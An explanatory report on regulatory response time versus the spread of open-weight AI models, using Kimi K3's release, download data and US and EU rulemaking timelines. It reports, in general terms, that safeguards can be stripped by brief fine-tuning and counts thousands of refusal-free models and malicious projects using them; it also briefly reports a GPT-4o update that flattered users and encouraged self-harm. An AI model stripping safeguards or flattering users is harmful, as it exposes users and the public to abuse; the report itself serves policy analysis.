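# Regulatory response time and the speed at which open-weight AI models spread

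## What open weights are and why timing matters to regulators

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. Meta, Mistral AI, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all released such models. Once a company publishes the weights, neither it nor a government can take them back. A government that wants a say over a release therefore has to act before publication. Whether it can do so depends on how long its procedures take and how early it learns of the planned release.

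### Weights, hosted access and derivatives

A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers used in those calculations. During training, the developer runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs improve. This takes a great deal of computing power, but the resulting weights are stored in files that are easy to copy.

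Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that developers often call a model "open" when they have shared only the weights and withheld the training data or code. Outsiders cannot rebuild such a model from scratch, so "open-weight" is a more exact term than "open-source". The weights still matter most to regulators because anyone who has them can adapt the model to new purposes.

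The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and users can reach the model only through a web page or an application programming interface (API) on servers that the developer or a partner runs. The developer can watch this traffic for abuse, turn customers away and replace the model. OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over three million downloads a month from the repository Hugging Face, which OpenAI could not withdraw in the same way. Governments can also use the developer's control. In 2026, a United States order took Anthropic's hosted Fable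 5 and Mythos 5 models offline within hours.

Published weights are hard to withdraw because other people hold copies. Hugging Face can delete a page, but people who have already downloaded the files can still share them. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) in the US Commerce Department, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B. Mistral AI released that model over BitTorrent, a protocol by which users send pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party controls the distribution. Patching fails too, because each holder can ignore the corrected version, and someone who wants the faulty behaviour will keep the old one. The developer cannot see who does so, because the model runs on the user's own machine or on rented servers. Takedown requests can still be of some use,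 since NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where there is an operator to approach.

A derivative is a model that someone makes from published weights. The usual method is fine-tuning, a further, much shorter round of training on new examples, such as text in a language the original handled badly. Other methods need no new data. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine; pruning drops weights that contribute little; merging combines several models. All of these methods typically cost far less than training a model from scratch, and so does removing the safeguards. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), citing the UK AI Security Institute, reports that removing them takes a few dozen training examples and a few minutes. Casper and colleagues write that people have fine-tuned thousands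 of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* nonetheless opposes restricting open weights, arguing that a restriction would not fix a weakness that closed models share. Researchers had carried out the same fine-tuning attack on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, because OpenAI offered fine-tuning through its API, as most commercial developers do. The paper is right about how the attack works, but once somebody notices it, OpenAI can inspect the training examples that customers submit or stop offering fine-tuning, while nobody can do either for a model on a stranger's computer.

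Developers can also choose arrangements between fully closed and fully open, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or widening access in stages so that problems have time to appear. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes closed deployments from irreversible open-weight releases. Precautions before an open-weight release are important because the release cannot be undone.

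### Binding rules and response time

A binding rule is one that a state can enforce. Legislatures make such rules by passing statutes, and agencies fill in the detail by writing regulations within the powers a statute gives them. A minister, or in the United States the president or the head of a department, can sometimes issue an order under existing legal powers, which is usually the quickest way. Courts mostly get involved afterwards, when the parties disagree about what a rule requires.

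Much of the guidance for AI developers is not binding in this sense. Özcan and colleagues describe two voluntary examples: the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the binding AI Act, and a risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST. Licence terms have legal force but are hard to enforce. Meta's prohibited military use, yet its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. Binding measures may also be short-lived. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed reporting requirements on developers of advanced models, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

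Response time is the time from the first evidence of a risk to a binding measure in force. It has four parts:

- Detection runs from the moment the evidence exists, perhaps in a company's own test results, until officials with the power to act know of it.
- Decision is the time those officials need to settle whether the evidence justifies a measure, and which one.
- Procedure covers the steps that the law demands before the measure takes effect, such as drafting, consultation, votes and publication.
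- Compliance is whatever time then passes until the people under the rule do as it requires.

Let the warning be the time from that same first evidence to the publication of the weights. A measure can control the release only if

detection + decision + procedure + compliance < warning.

A regulator's response time is the sum of several stages, so speeding up one of them may achieve nothing. In a hypothetical case, a closed model shows a dangerous capability in January, and a developer will release an open-weight model with the same capability in July, which gives regulators six months' warning. Officials take one month to learn of the capability, three to deliberate and twelve to complete the procedure, then allow one for compliance. The total is 17 months, so the measure takes effect 11 months too late. Halving the procedure would be a major reform, but the total would still be 11 months,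 five months too late. An emergency power that cut the procedure to a few days would reduce the total to about five months, just soon enough, and deliberation would then be the longest stage. In practice the stages can overlap a little, since officials can draft a measure while they are still deciding, but the comparison stays the same.

The warning may also be far shorter than six months. A government that first noticed Kimi K3 when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced it in 2026 had eleven days before the weights were released. If the first evidence comes from people already using the published weights, a government has no warning and cannot respond to that release in time.

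### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

The complaint that control arrives too late is much older than modern AI. Its best-known form comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. Collingridge argued that society can still control a technology early in its life but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

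A technology is hard to control late because it has become entrenched. Other technologies depend on it, firms and users have arranged their affairs around it, and the people who profit from it resist change. In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) find that Collingridge's argument rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and who has the power to steer. They also note that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. That vagueness largely disappears with open weights, because they are published on a particular day.

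*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not regard the dilemma as insurmountable. The remedy was to favour technologies whose mistakes are quick to discover and cheap to correct. Genus and Stirling explain that Collingridge used "control cost" for the cost of remedying a mistaken decision, and blamed large, inflexible projects such as nuclear power for both high control costs and long response times. Collingridge therefore advised against decisions that cannot be taken in small steps. Publishing a model's weights is a nearly pure example of such a decision, unless the developer has first tried the model out on a limited group.

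*The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects evidence that science and technology have accelerated while legal institutions have not, a mismatch known as the "pacing problem". Marchant describes two separate failings. The first is that legislators write laws as if circumstances will not change. For example, the US Congress tied a set of clean-air obligations to the existing ozone standard, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to revisit that standard periodically. The second is that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. When a federal appeals court ruled in the Microsoft antitrust case in 2001, it was judging conduct from six years before, which the judges described as close to an eternity in the computer industry. Marchant's suggested remedies include faster rulemaking,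 laws with expiry dates, and rules that state principles instead of detailed requirements.

In the introduction to the same book, Andrew Askland argues that the law can't reasonably wait until a new product is about to reach the public, partly because the design may be "locked in" by then. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies both ideas to AI and treats the pacing problem as making Collingridge's dilemma worse.

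Late regulation has often been tolerable. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that control tends to lag and then catch up. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. The article counts this pattern as a success only where the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. Late regulation can work for cars partly because old ones wear out and their replacements have to meet the new standard. Model weights don't wear out, so even after most users move on to better models, an old model that could help somebody build a weapon can still do so years later.

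Collingridge's difficulty of controlling a technology once it is widely used is worse for open weights, because they cannot be withdrawn after release. His other difficulty, predicting a technology's effects early on, is milder where closed models reach new capabilities first. Tests on those models give officials some idea of what open-weight models will be able to do later, which is more information than regulators usually had in Collingridge's day.

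### The NTIA recommendation of July 2024

Foreknowledge of this kind is still uncertain, and acting on it has drawbacks. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The US government had to take a position on this dilemma for open weights in 2024. Executive Order 14110 had asked the Commerce Department for a report, and NTIA invited public comments that February, received 332 and published its conclusions in July.

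The agency considered restricting the availability of weights, monitoring the models while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It chose monitoring while building that capacity. It assessed marginal risk, which is the risk that open weights add to what closed models and other existing technologies already pose. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, and argued that a ban would cut off the research needed to find out.

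NTIA's *Recommendations* chapter asks the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it. For each risk, officials would keep one or more indicators, each with a threshold, and a set of possible responses. They would consider intervening when an indicator reached its threshold. They would also track what NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", the lead time between leading closed models achieving a capability and open-weight models matching it. NTIA wanted this measured because restrictions work best before any open-weight model has the capability, which may be impossible to remove afterwards.

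This choice made response time decisive. A government that restricts open weights immediately, or decides never to restrict them, doesn't need to act quickly later. A government that watches and waits relies on being able to complete all four parts of the response after the alarm and before the release.

NTIA acknowledged that the US government did not "currently have the capacity to monitor and effectively respond" to many of the risks. It warned that the evidence for a restriction might emerge only after developers had built or released the models, and that any restriction would depend in significant part on other countries agreeing to it. It named the Export Administration Act (an export control statute) and new legislation from Congress as possible legal routes. It did not examine the legal authority in detail, although how long the procedure takes depends mostly on which route a government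 chooses.

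## How fast published weights and their derivatives spread

Governments have little time to act once the weights are public, whichever legal route they choose. Anyone with a fast internet connection can download the weights within an hour, and modified versions follow in a day or two. Usable capability spreads more slowly, because the files are useless without a machine large enough to run them. Kimi K3 is a good case for measuring how fast both the files and usable capability spread, because it was larger than any earlier open-weight model and several of the companies and volunteers who handled it published dated notes.

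### Kimi K3's release night

Moonshot AI put K3's weights on Hugging Face at about 11 pm in Beijing on 27 July 2026, which was late afternoon in western Europe and morning in the United States. According to Wallstreetcn's *刚刚Kimi K3开源！2.8万亿参数全面开放*, a Chinese news report, nearly 3,700 developers were waiting for the page half an hour before it opened. Thirty minutes after the release, K3 had over 4,000 likes and led Hugging Face's trending list. iFeng's *月之暗面全面开源Kimi K3，30分钟登顶开源社区趋势榜* (2026) reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called this the fastest growth of any release so far. Likes measure attention, though, and few of the people who liked K3 can have downloaded the whole model by then.

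iFeng also lists companies that supported K3 the same day. In China, Huawei announced support on its Ascend chips and Alibaba Cloud on its own hardware. Baseten and Fireworks in the United States and Nebius in the Netherlands announced hosting, so that customers could use K3 through an API without downloading anything. Cursor and Cognition added it to their coding tools.

Much of this speed came from preparation. A host needs an inference engine, the software that loads the weights onto the processors and handles users' requests. K3's unusual design required changes to vLLM and SGLang, two widely used free engines. Five days before the release, vLLM (2026) announced that its developers were finishing this work with Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD. Baseten also had a copy of the weights before the public could download them. Its engineers thank Moonshot for early access in *How to build a day-0 API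 for Kimi K3* and describe testing the model on unreleased versions of both engines.

Both engines supported K3 on release day. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) adds that Miles, a program for training models further, also supported it that day, so anyone with enough hardware could start modifying K3 at once.

Because the engines are free, this work also helped companies outside the partnership. Umans, a self-funded host, had no early access and no agreement with Moonshot. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* recounts how the company downloaded the public files, offered K3 to customers the same day and opened it for general use on 1 August. A developer can give its chosen partners a head start, but it can't keep other technically capable hosts out for long.

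In early November Moonshot published the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, already available through its API. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Huawei again announced support, and vLLM again had its engine ready on the first day.

### How long the files take to copy

A first estimate needs only the number of parameters and their precision. K3 stores most of its weights at 4 bits each, so

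2.8 trillion × 4 bits = 11.2 trillion bits = 1.4 terabytes (TB).

A 1.4-terabyte set of model weights takes about three hours to transfer over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. At 10 gigabits per second, a speed within reach of any data centre, it takes 19 minutes.

The real repository is about a tenth larger, with 96 weight files that total roughly 1.56 TB by Umans's count. It is larger partly because K3's number format, MXFP4, adds a shared 8-bit scale to each block of 32 weights, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight. K3 also uses this format only for its "experts", the parts of the model that it activates a few at a time. The other weights take 16 bits each, according to *Kimi K3*, a guide from Unsloth, a company that makes compressed models. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, by the Hugging Face user GrEarl, puts the experts at 2.72 trillion of the model's 2.78 trillion parameters. The experts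 should then fill about 1.45 TB and the other weights 0.12 TB, for a total within one per cent of the measured size.

The table gives the shortest possible times for the real repository, for Unsloth's smallest compressed version of K3, and for an ordinary small model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each.

| Files | Size | 100 megabits/s | 1 gigabit/s | 10 gigabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, complete | 1,560 GB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |
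| Kimi K3, smallest Unsloth version | 594 GB | 13 hours | 79 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 8-billion-parameter model | 4 GB | 5 minutes | 32 seconds | 3 seconds |

Actual downloads are slower, since connections rarely hold their top speed and thousands of people may be using the same servers. But every holder can become a new source. If each holder has a 10-gigabit connection and passes the complete K3 to one new person at a time, the number of copies doubles every 21 minutes and passes a thousand after three and a half hours. BitTorrent can be faster, because users forward pieces before they have the whole file. Few people want 1.56 TB of weights, so this is an upper limit on speed rather than a forecast. Still, even an order issued within hours of publication, as quick as the one that took Fable 5 offline, would arrive after the first copies were complete.

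### Downloads over weeks and months

Nobody has a count of all copies. The nearest substitute is Hugging Face's download statistics, which researchers have used in different ways.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked the cumulative downloads of about 1,500 prominent open-weight language models daily from July 2025 and compared the models by days since release. Kimi K2.5 is an earlier and smaller Moonshot model, gpt-oss-120b is OpenAI's, and DeepSeek OCR is a small model that reads text in images.

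| Model | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100,000 | 1.4 million | 10.4 million | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 429,000 | 2.7 million | 10.3 million | 21.5 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25,000 | 114,000 | 648,000 | – |
| DeepSeek OCR | 302,000 | 4.3 million | 12.8 million | 21.4 million |

These figures count every request to Hugging Face for a model's files, including those from automated tests that fetch the same model repeatedly, so they can overstate the number of people or copies. They can also understate use, since a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers from it adds only one to the total. Lambert and Brand note that people also get models from other sites, such as the Chinese repository ModelScope.

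Kimi K2.5 received only about one per cent of its 90-day download total in the first week, so most of the use that downloads reflect came later. A government that wants to limit how widely people use a model may therefore still benefit from acting after a week. But if it wants to keep the weights away from a few dangerous people, 100,000 downloads are already far too many, and so are DeepSeek V3.2's 25,000.

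Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, cleaned the data more thoroughly. They used Hugging Face's internal weekly records from June 2020 to August 2025, counted each user at most once a day per model and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. They found that a layer of intermediaries had emerged between developers and users. Three groups that mostly convert other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Many users therefore get a model from someone other than its developer, and losing the developer's own page would hardly affect them.

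Derivatives also have derivatives. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and drew family trees from the parent models that uploaders declared. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantization. The ten largest families followed an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then fast, then levelling off. The method depends on honest labels, and it misses derivatives with no declared parent and those people keep on their own machines.

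### The first compressed versions

For the first hours of a release, individual uploads are better evidence than these totals. GrEarl's compressed version of K3 is well documented. The first attempt, in 96 parts, was unusable because the names and descriptions of the data contained errors. By 28 July GrEarl had replaced it with a version of 865 gibibytes (929 GB), about 60% of the original size. Another user reported the same day that it ran on one Amazon cloud server with eight Nvidia B200 processors and answered questions coherently at about 17 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second. All this happened within 33 hours of the release, counting to the end of 28 July in Universal Time.

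GrEarl does not own enough hardware to run K3. Compressing a model is much easier than running it, since a program can work through the weights piece by piece. The rebuild took 38.5 minutes and cost an estimated $7.66.

Unsloth's versions followed on 29 July, according to the online guide *Kimi K3 GGUF*. They ranged from 594 GB to the full size. Unsloth measured how often each version's top choice for the next token matched the original model's. The smallest matched 79% of the time, and an 861 GB version 90%. Some rival versions were far worse. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and one 619 GB version had a perplexity of 55, against 2.6 for Unsloth's smallest and 1.5 for the uncompressed model. A count of early derivatives will therefore include some that hardly work.

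Later versions were smaller. Another Hugging Face upload, also titled *Kimi K3 GGUF*, takes up 330 GB, about 21% of the original size. According to its page, it matches the full model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, but scores 79% instead of 85% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

### Versions without refusals

Developers usually train models to refuse some requests, and other people publish versions with this behaviour removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) is the most recent count. The company searched Hugging Face by keyword, went through the uploads of known producers and had GPT-5 classify the 17,727 candidates. It found 3,471 original refusal-free models and 8,164 compressed copies of such models from January 2024 to early March 2026, or 2.4 copies per original. No human checked the classifications, so the totals are approximate.

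*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that used a different method, identified 11,598 refusal-free models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. It applied machine learning to a graph of the links between models and didn't separate originals from copies. 10a Labs' originals and copies add up to a similar total, 11,635, but the two studies cover different periods, so the close match may be chance. Both studies found a steep rise. In Lin and colleagues' data, the number of new refusal-free models grew from 42 to 872 between April 2023 and March 2025. In 10a Labs' data, producers published about 89 originals a month until a new tool automated the work in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

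10a Labs organised its figures by calendar month, not by the age of the underlying model, so they don't show directly how soon a new release loses its refusals. As a rough guide, one producer it cites used the automated tool to modify 72 families of models in 79 days, or close to one a day. It is therefore safer to assume a delay of days than of weeks for a small, popular model. Very large models may take longer, because far fewer people have the machines to modify and test something like K3. About 41% of the uploads that 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that fits on a good laptop.

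Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, whereas the originals came from at least 1,055 accounts, most of which had published only one. The largest of the three takes requests from users and runs a partly automated process. Hugging Face no longer hosts the files of another, but 10a Labs reports that copies remain available elsewhere.

10a Labs also found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended refusal-free models, and classed a quarter of them as openly malicious. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Growth accelerated in mid-2025, months before the new tool multiplied the supply of models. The acceleration coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that installs and starts a model with one command. The timing doesn't prove that these improvements caused the growth, but it suggests that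 the difficulty of using the models had limited new projects more than any shortage of models.

### Having the files and running the model

The hardware K3 needs is a much bigger obstacle than an awkward installation. To answer at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold the weights in fast memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 processors has 1,536 GB of it, slightly less than the uncompressed weights alone take up. Umans therefore began with two such servers, which together could safely handle only two long automated tasks at a time. It later moved to two servers with the larger B300 processors. Baseten needs eight GB300 processors for each running copy. According to a brokerage quoted by iFeng, Moonshot itself puts the minimum for efficient service at 64 processors.

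Few individuals have hardware that can run the largest open-weight models. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* said that Mac owners' computers probably couldn't run the model, and that Ollama, which people normally use to run models on their own machines, was offering K3 only through the cloud. Longpre and colleagues found the same divide across Hugging Face. The mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A minority of users with powerful machines accounts for most of the growth in the mean.

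Most K3 users therefore go through a host, which has much the same control over its customers as the developer of a closed model. But the person who tested GrEarl's version needed one cloud server and had the model working a day after its release. A criminal group with money could do the same. The hardware requirement therefore limits the number of independent operators but doesn't exclude those a regulator would worry about most.

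The gap between having a model's weights and being able to run them was much narrower in March 2023. Meta had just released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access. About a week after the release, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan. Within two weeks of the leak, a volunteer's program was running the smallest version, with 7 billion parameters, on a MacBook. By then, researchers at Stanford had also published Alpaca, a chatbot they had made from the same version for under $600.

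Developers now publish the most capable open-weight models deliberately, with hosts and chip makers ready on release day. After LLaMA leaked, volunteers had to write the software to run it on a laptop, whereas compression is now a routine and partly automated service. But K3 has 43 times as many parameters as the largest LLaMA model, and no laptop can hold even the 330 GB version in memory.

### When frontier performance reaches home computers

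Smaller models keep improving, so the performance of today's largest models eventually becomes available on cheaper machines. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run open-weight models that matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card then cost less than $2,500. Epoch AI warned that the delay may be somewhat longer in everyday use, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

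*Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model able to run on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, the most that Apple offered throughout the period. On an index that combines several benchmarks, the best score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. Doubling the score does not mean doubling the ability, so the article takes the index too literally when it describes this as intelligence doubling every 10.7 months. But because the memory limit stayed the same, better models and better compression must explain most of the gain.

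Ahmad Osman, whose company Osmantic works on AI that people run themselves, expects a longer wait. In *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), he forecast that a model running on one RTX 5090 graphics card would match GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 is weaker than K3, scoring 46 against K3's 68 on a software engineering benchmark that Unsloth reproduces. The forecast is one person's judgement, but Osman has no obvious reason to exaggerate the delay. A range of 6 to 18 months seems reasonable for now, which would bring performance like K3's to a gaming computer between early 2027 and early 2028.

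K3's abilities are more likely to reach home computers through a smaller model that has not yet been published than through K3 itself. An RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, about a tenth of what the 330 GB version of K3 requires, and compressing that version enough to fit would probably ruin it. A rule that came too late for K3 could still apply to the smaller model.

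## How long ordinary lawmaking and rulemaking take

A rule would have to be in force within roughly 6 to 18 months of K3's release to reach that smaller model in time. An ordinary US regulation takes about a year to go from published proposal to final text, and drafting the proposal often takes at least as long. The European Union took 63 months to go from the first proposal of its AI Act to enforceable duties for developers of general-purpose models.

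### The steps of a US regulation

US agencies make most regulations by notice-and-comment rulemaking under the Administrative Procedure Act, in which they propose a rule, take public comments and issue a final version. They can regulate only within powers that Congress has granted. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that no US agency has the power to restrict the publication of open weights. They expect courts to require explicit authorisation, because the Supreme Court did so in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) for rules of major economic or political significance. If they are right, Congress would have to pass a statute first, and setting up any new agency it created could take years. NTIA was more hopeful about existing powers and named export control law as a possible basis.

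An agency that has the power to act starts by drafting a rule, and the law sets no minimum time for this. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, had trouble establishing when drafting begins, because staff sometimes work on an issue for years before anyone opens a formal file. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) examined 16 significant rules, chosen at random from those that four agencies issued between January 2006 and May 2008. For most of them, at least half of the rulemaking time had passed before the agency published its proposal and the public first saw the text.

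The draft then goes to the White House, where the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant rules twice, before the proposal and before the final version. These reviews also have no minimum length. According to The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013), an executive order allows 90 days for each review, plus one extension of up to 30. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Timeliness of OIRA Reviews* reports that the average was 51 days from 1994 to 2011, but rose to 79 days in 2012 and 140 in the first half of 2013, exceeding the 120-day limit. Crews (2026), in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, counts 449 reviews in 2025 and puts the typical length at about two and a half months.

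After the review, the agency publishes its proposal and invites comments. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't set the length of the comment period, but the same executive order recommends at least 60 days in most cases. The agency must then consider the comments, respond to the significant points, and redo its analysis if the rule changes much.

Researchers have measured the time from proposed rule to final rule better than any other stage, because both are published on a known date. The Regulatory Review's *Scholars laud rulemaking's efficiency* summarises the work of Jason Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee at the University of Wisconsin, who used the government's listing of planned and pending rules. The median time was 12 months and the mean 18, and about one rule in ten took more than three years. The median varied widely by agency, with three months at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric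 Administration and 24 at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

A final rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication. For a major rule, roughly one with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, the minimum is 60 days. An agency with "good cause", such as an emergency, can waive these delays and even skip the proposal. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) found that agencies issued 128 of 1,177 major rules without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025. Of these, 55 were responses to the COVID-19 pandemic.

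Opponents can still challenge a rule in court, and its legality may remain unsettled for years. The Supreme Court's 2022 decision in *West Virginia v. EPA* concerned a power-plant rule from 2015. Judges strike down rules they find "arbitrary and capricious", including rules that ignore an important part of the problem or contradict the agency's own evidence. According to Mark and Scher, AI poses a particular difficulty because an agency would have to justify precise criteria for a dangerous model, and the technology may change before the agency finishes its research.

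Congress can also cancel a recent rule with a fast-track resolution. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Rules Took Years to Craft…* found that 15 such repeals took 48 days on average.

### Why the measured totals differ

Estimates of the whole process range from about a year to more than seven, mainly because researchers measure from different starting points and study different agencies. For example, the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* examined major rules across the government, while GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) looked only at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

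| Source | Rules | Clock starts at | Time to final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Rules in the government's listing | Published proposal | Median 12 months |
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First entry in the same listing | Median 401 days |
| GAO, 2009 | 16 significant rules, 2006–2008 | Agency's own estimate of its start | Mean 4 years, range 1 to nearly 14 |
| GAO, 2012 | OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | Start of development | Mean over 7 years, range 15 months to 19 years |

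GAO warns that its 16 rules do not represent all agencies. The four rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission averaged just over a year, those from the Environmental Protection Agency five and a half years and those from the FDA seven. The Cato Institute's sample is much larger, but it probably understates how long some rules took, since an agency may begin work on a rule before listing it. Excluding the 22 rules that agencies issued without a proposal and before any listing raises the median to 440 days.

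The two organisations outside government that publish on this subject both have a position to defend. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks agencies regulate too readily and uses its figures to argue that the process doesn't need to be faster. Public Citizen, a consumer group that favours stronger regulation, emphasises the slow cases. Its report *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* found that economically significant rules took 4.4 years on average when the agency first published an advance notice asking for information, twice as long as rules without one. An agency new to AI might well want to publish such a notice.

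A restriction on publishing open weights would probably take longer than the median rule, because companies, researchers and civil liberties groups would resist it. OSHA's rules nearly always meet resistance from industry, and the four major ones in the Cato Institute's sample took a decade on average. But agencies can move faster when a president cares about the result. In 2011 and 2012, the Obama administration completed 61 major rules under the banking and health insurance laws Congress had passed in 2010.

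The median time from proposal to final rule is 12 months, and the 60-day wait before a major rule takes effect brings the total to 14. For a major rule on that schedule to take effect within 18 months of K3's release, the agency would have to propose it within four months of the release.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 without specific rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament and the member governments were still negotiating the act when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models. The duties then came into force in stages.

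| Stage | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Political agreement | 9 December 2023 | 32 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Duties for new general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| Deadline for models on the market before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 75 |

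ChatGPT's release is a better starting point for measuring response time than the 2021 proposal, which was not a response to general-purpose models. From that release, the EU took 32 months to impose duties on developers of these models and 44 months to be able to enforce them. Two years of the 44 months came after the Act entered into force, because legislators had given developers time to prepare and the Commission time to build an enforcement office. Moonshot AI published K3's weights six days before the enforcement powers began.

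The Act's dates are hard to change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, by up to 16 months from August 2026. The Parliament and the member governments had to agree on the postponement before that August for companies to avoid the original deadline. The proposal did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

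Changing a technical threshold is quicker than changing the Act. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk", which brings extra duties such as testing for dangerous capabilities. The Commission can change this figure by a delegated act, which it adopts itself under powers the legislators have given it. It has to consult national experts and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public feedback. Article 97 then gives the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. A new threshold therefore takes effect about four to seven months after the draft is published, unless both institutions say early on that they have no objection. The Commission can also designate an individual model as posing systemic risk without changing the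 threshold.

Governments that already had suitable powers moved faster. In March 2023, 120 days after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It used the EU's general privacy law, which had applied since 2018. OpenAI complied by blocking access from Italy.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States came close to having a licensing system for model weights in 2025. Congress has exempted export controls from notice and comment, so the Commerce Department could release its AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January as an interim final rule, without proposing it first. Press reports of plans to limit AI chip exports country by country had appeared about three months earlier. The rule required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world, and to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than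 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

The rule did not cover published weights, because the department judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since foreigners could already download something better. As open models improved, the rule would therefore have exempted more closed models without any further decision by the department.

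The rule took effect at once, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. President Trump took office a week after its release, and on 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The exemption from notice and comment had probably saved a year or more, but the new government abandoned the policy during the four months allowed for compliance.

### When officials cannot agree

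In the same year the Trump administration considered four measures against Chinese AI models and shelved all of them. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which relies on unnamed sources, describes them:

- The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off US access to their models without a licence.
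- The department also circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over supply chains against Chinese open-source models.
- The White House considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory about Chinese labs, which would have bound nobody but discouraged companies from using their models.

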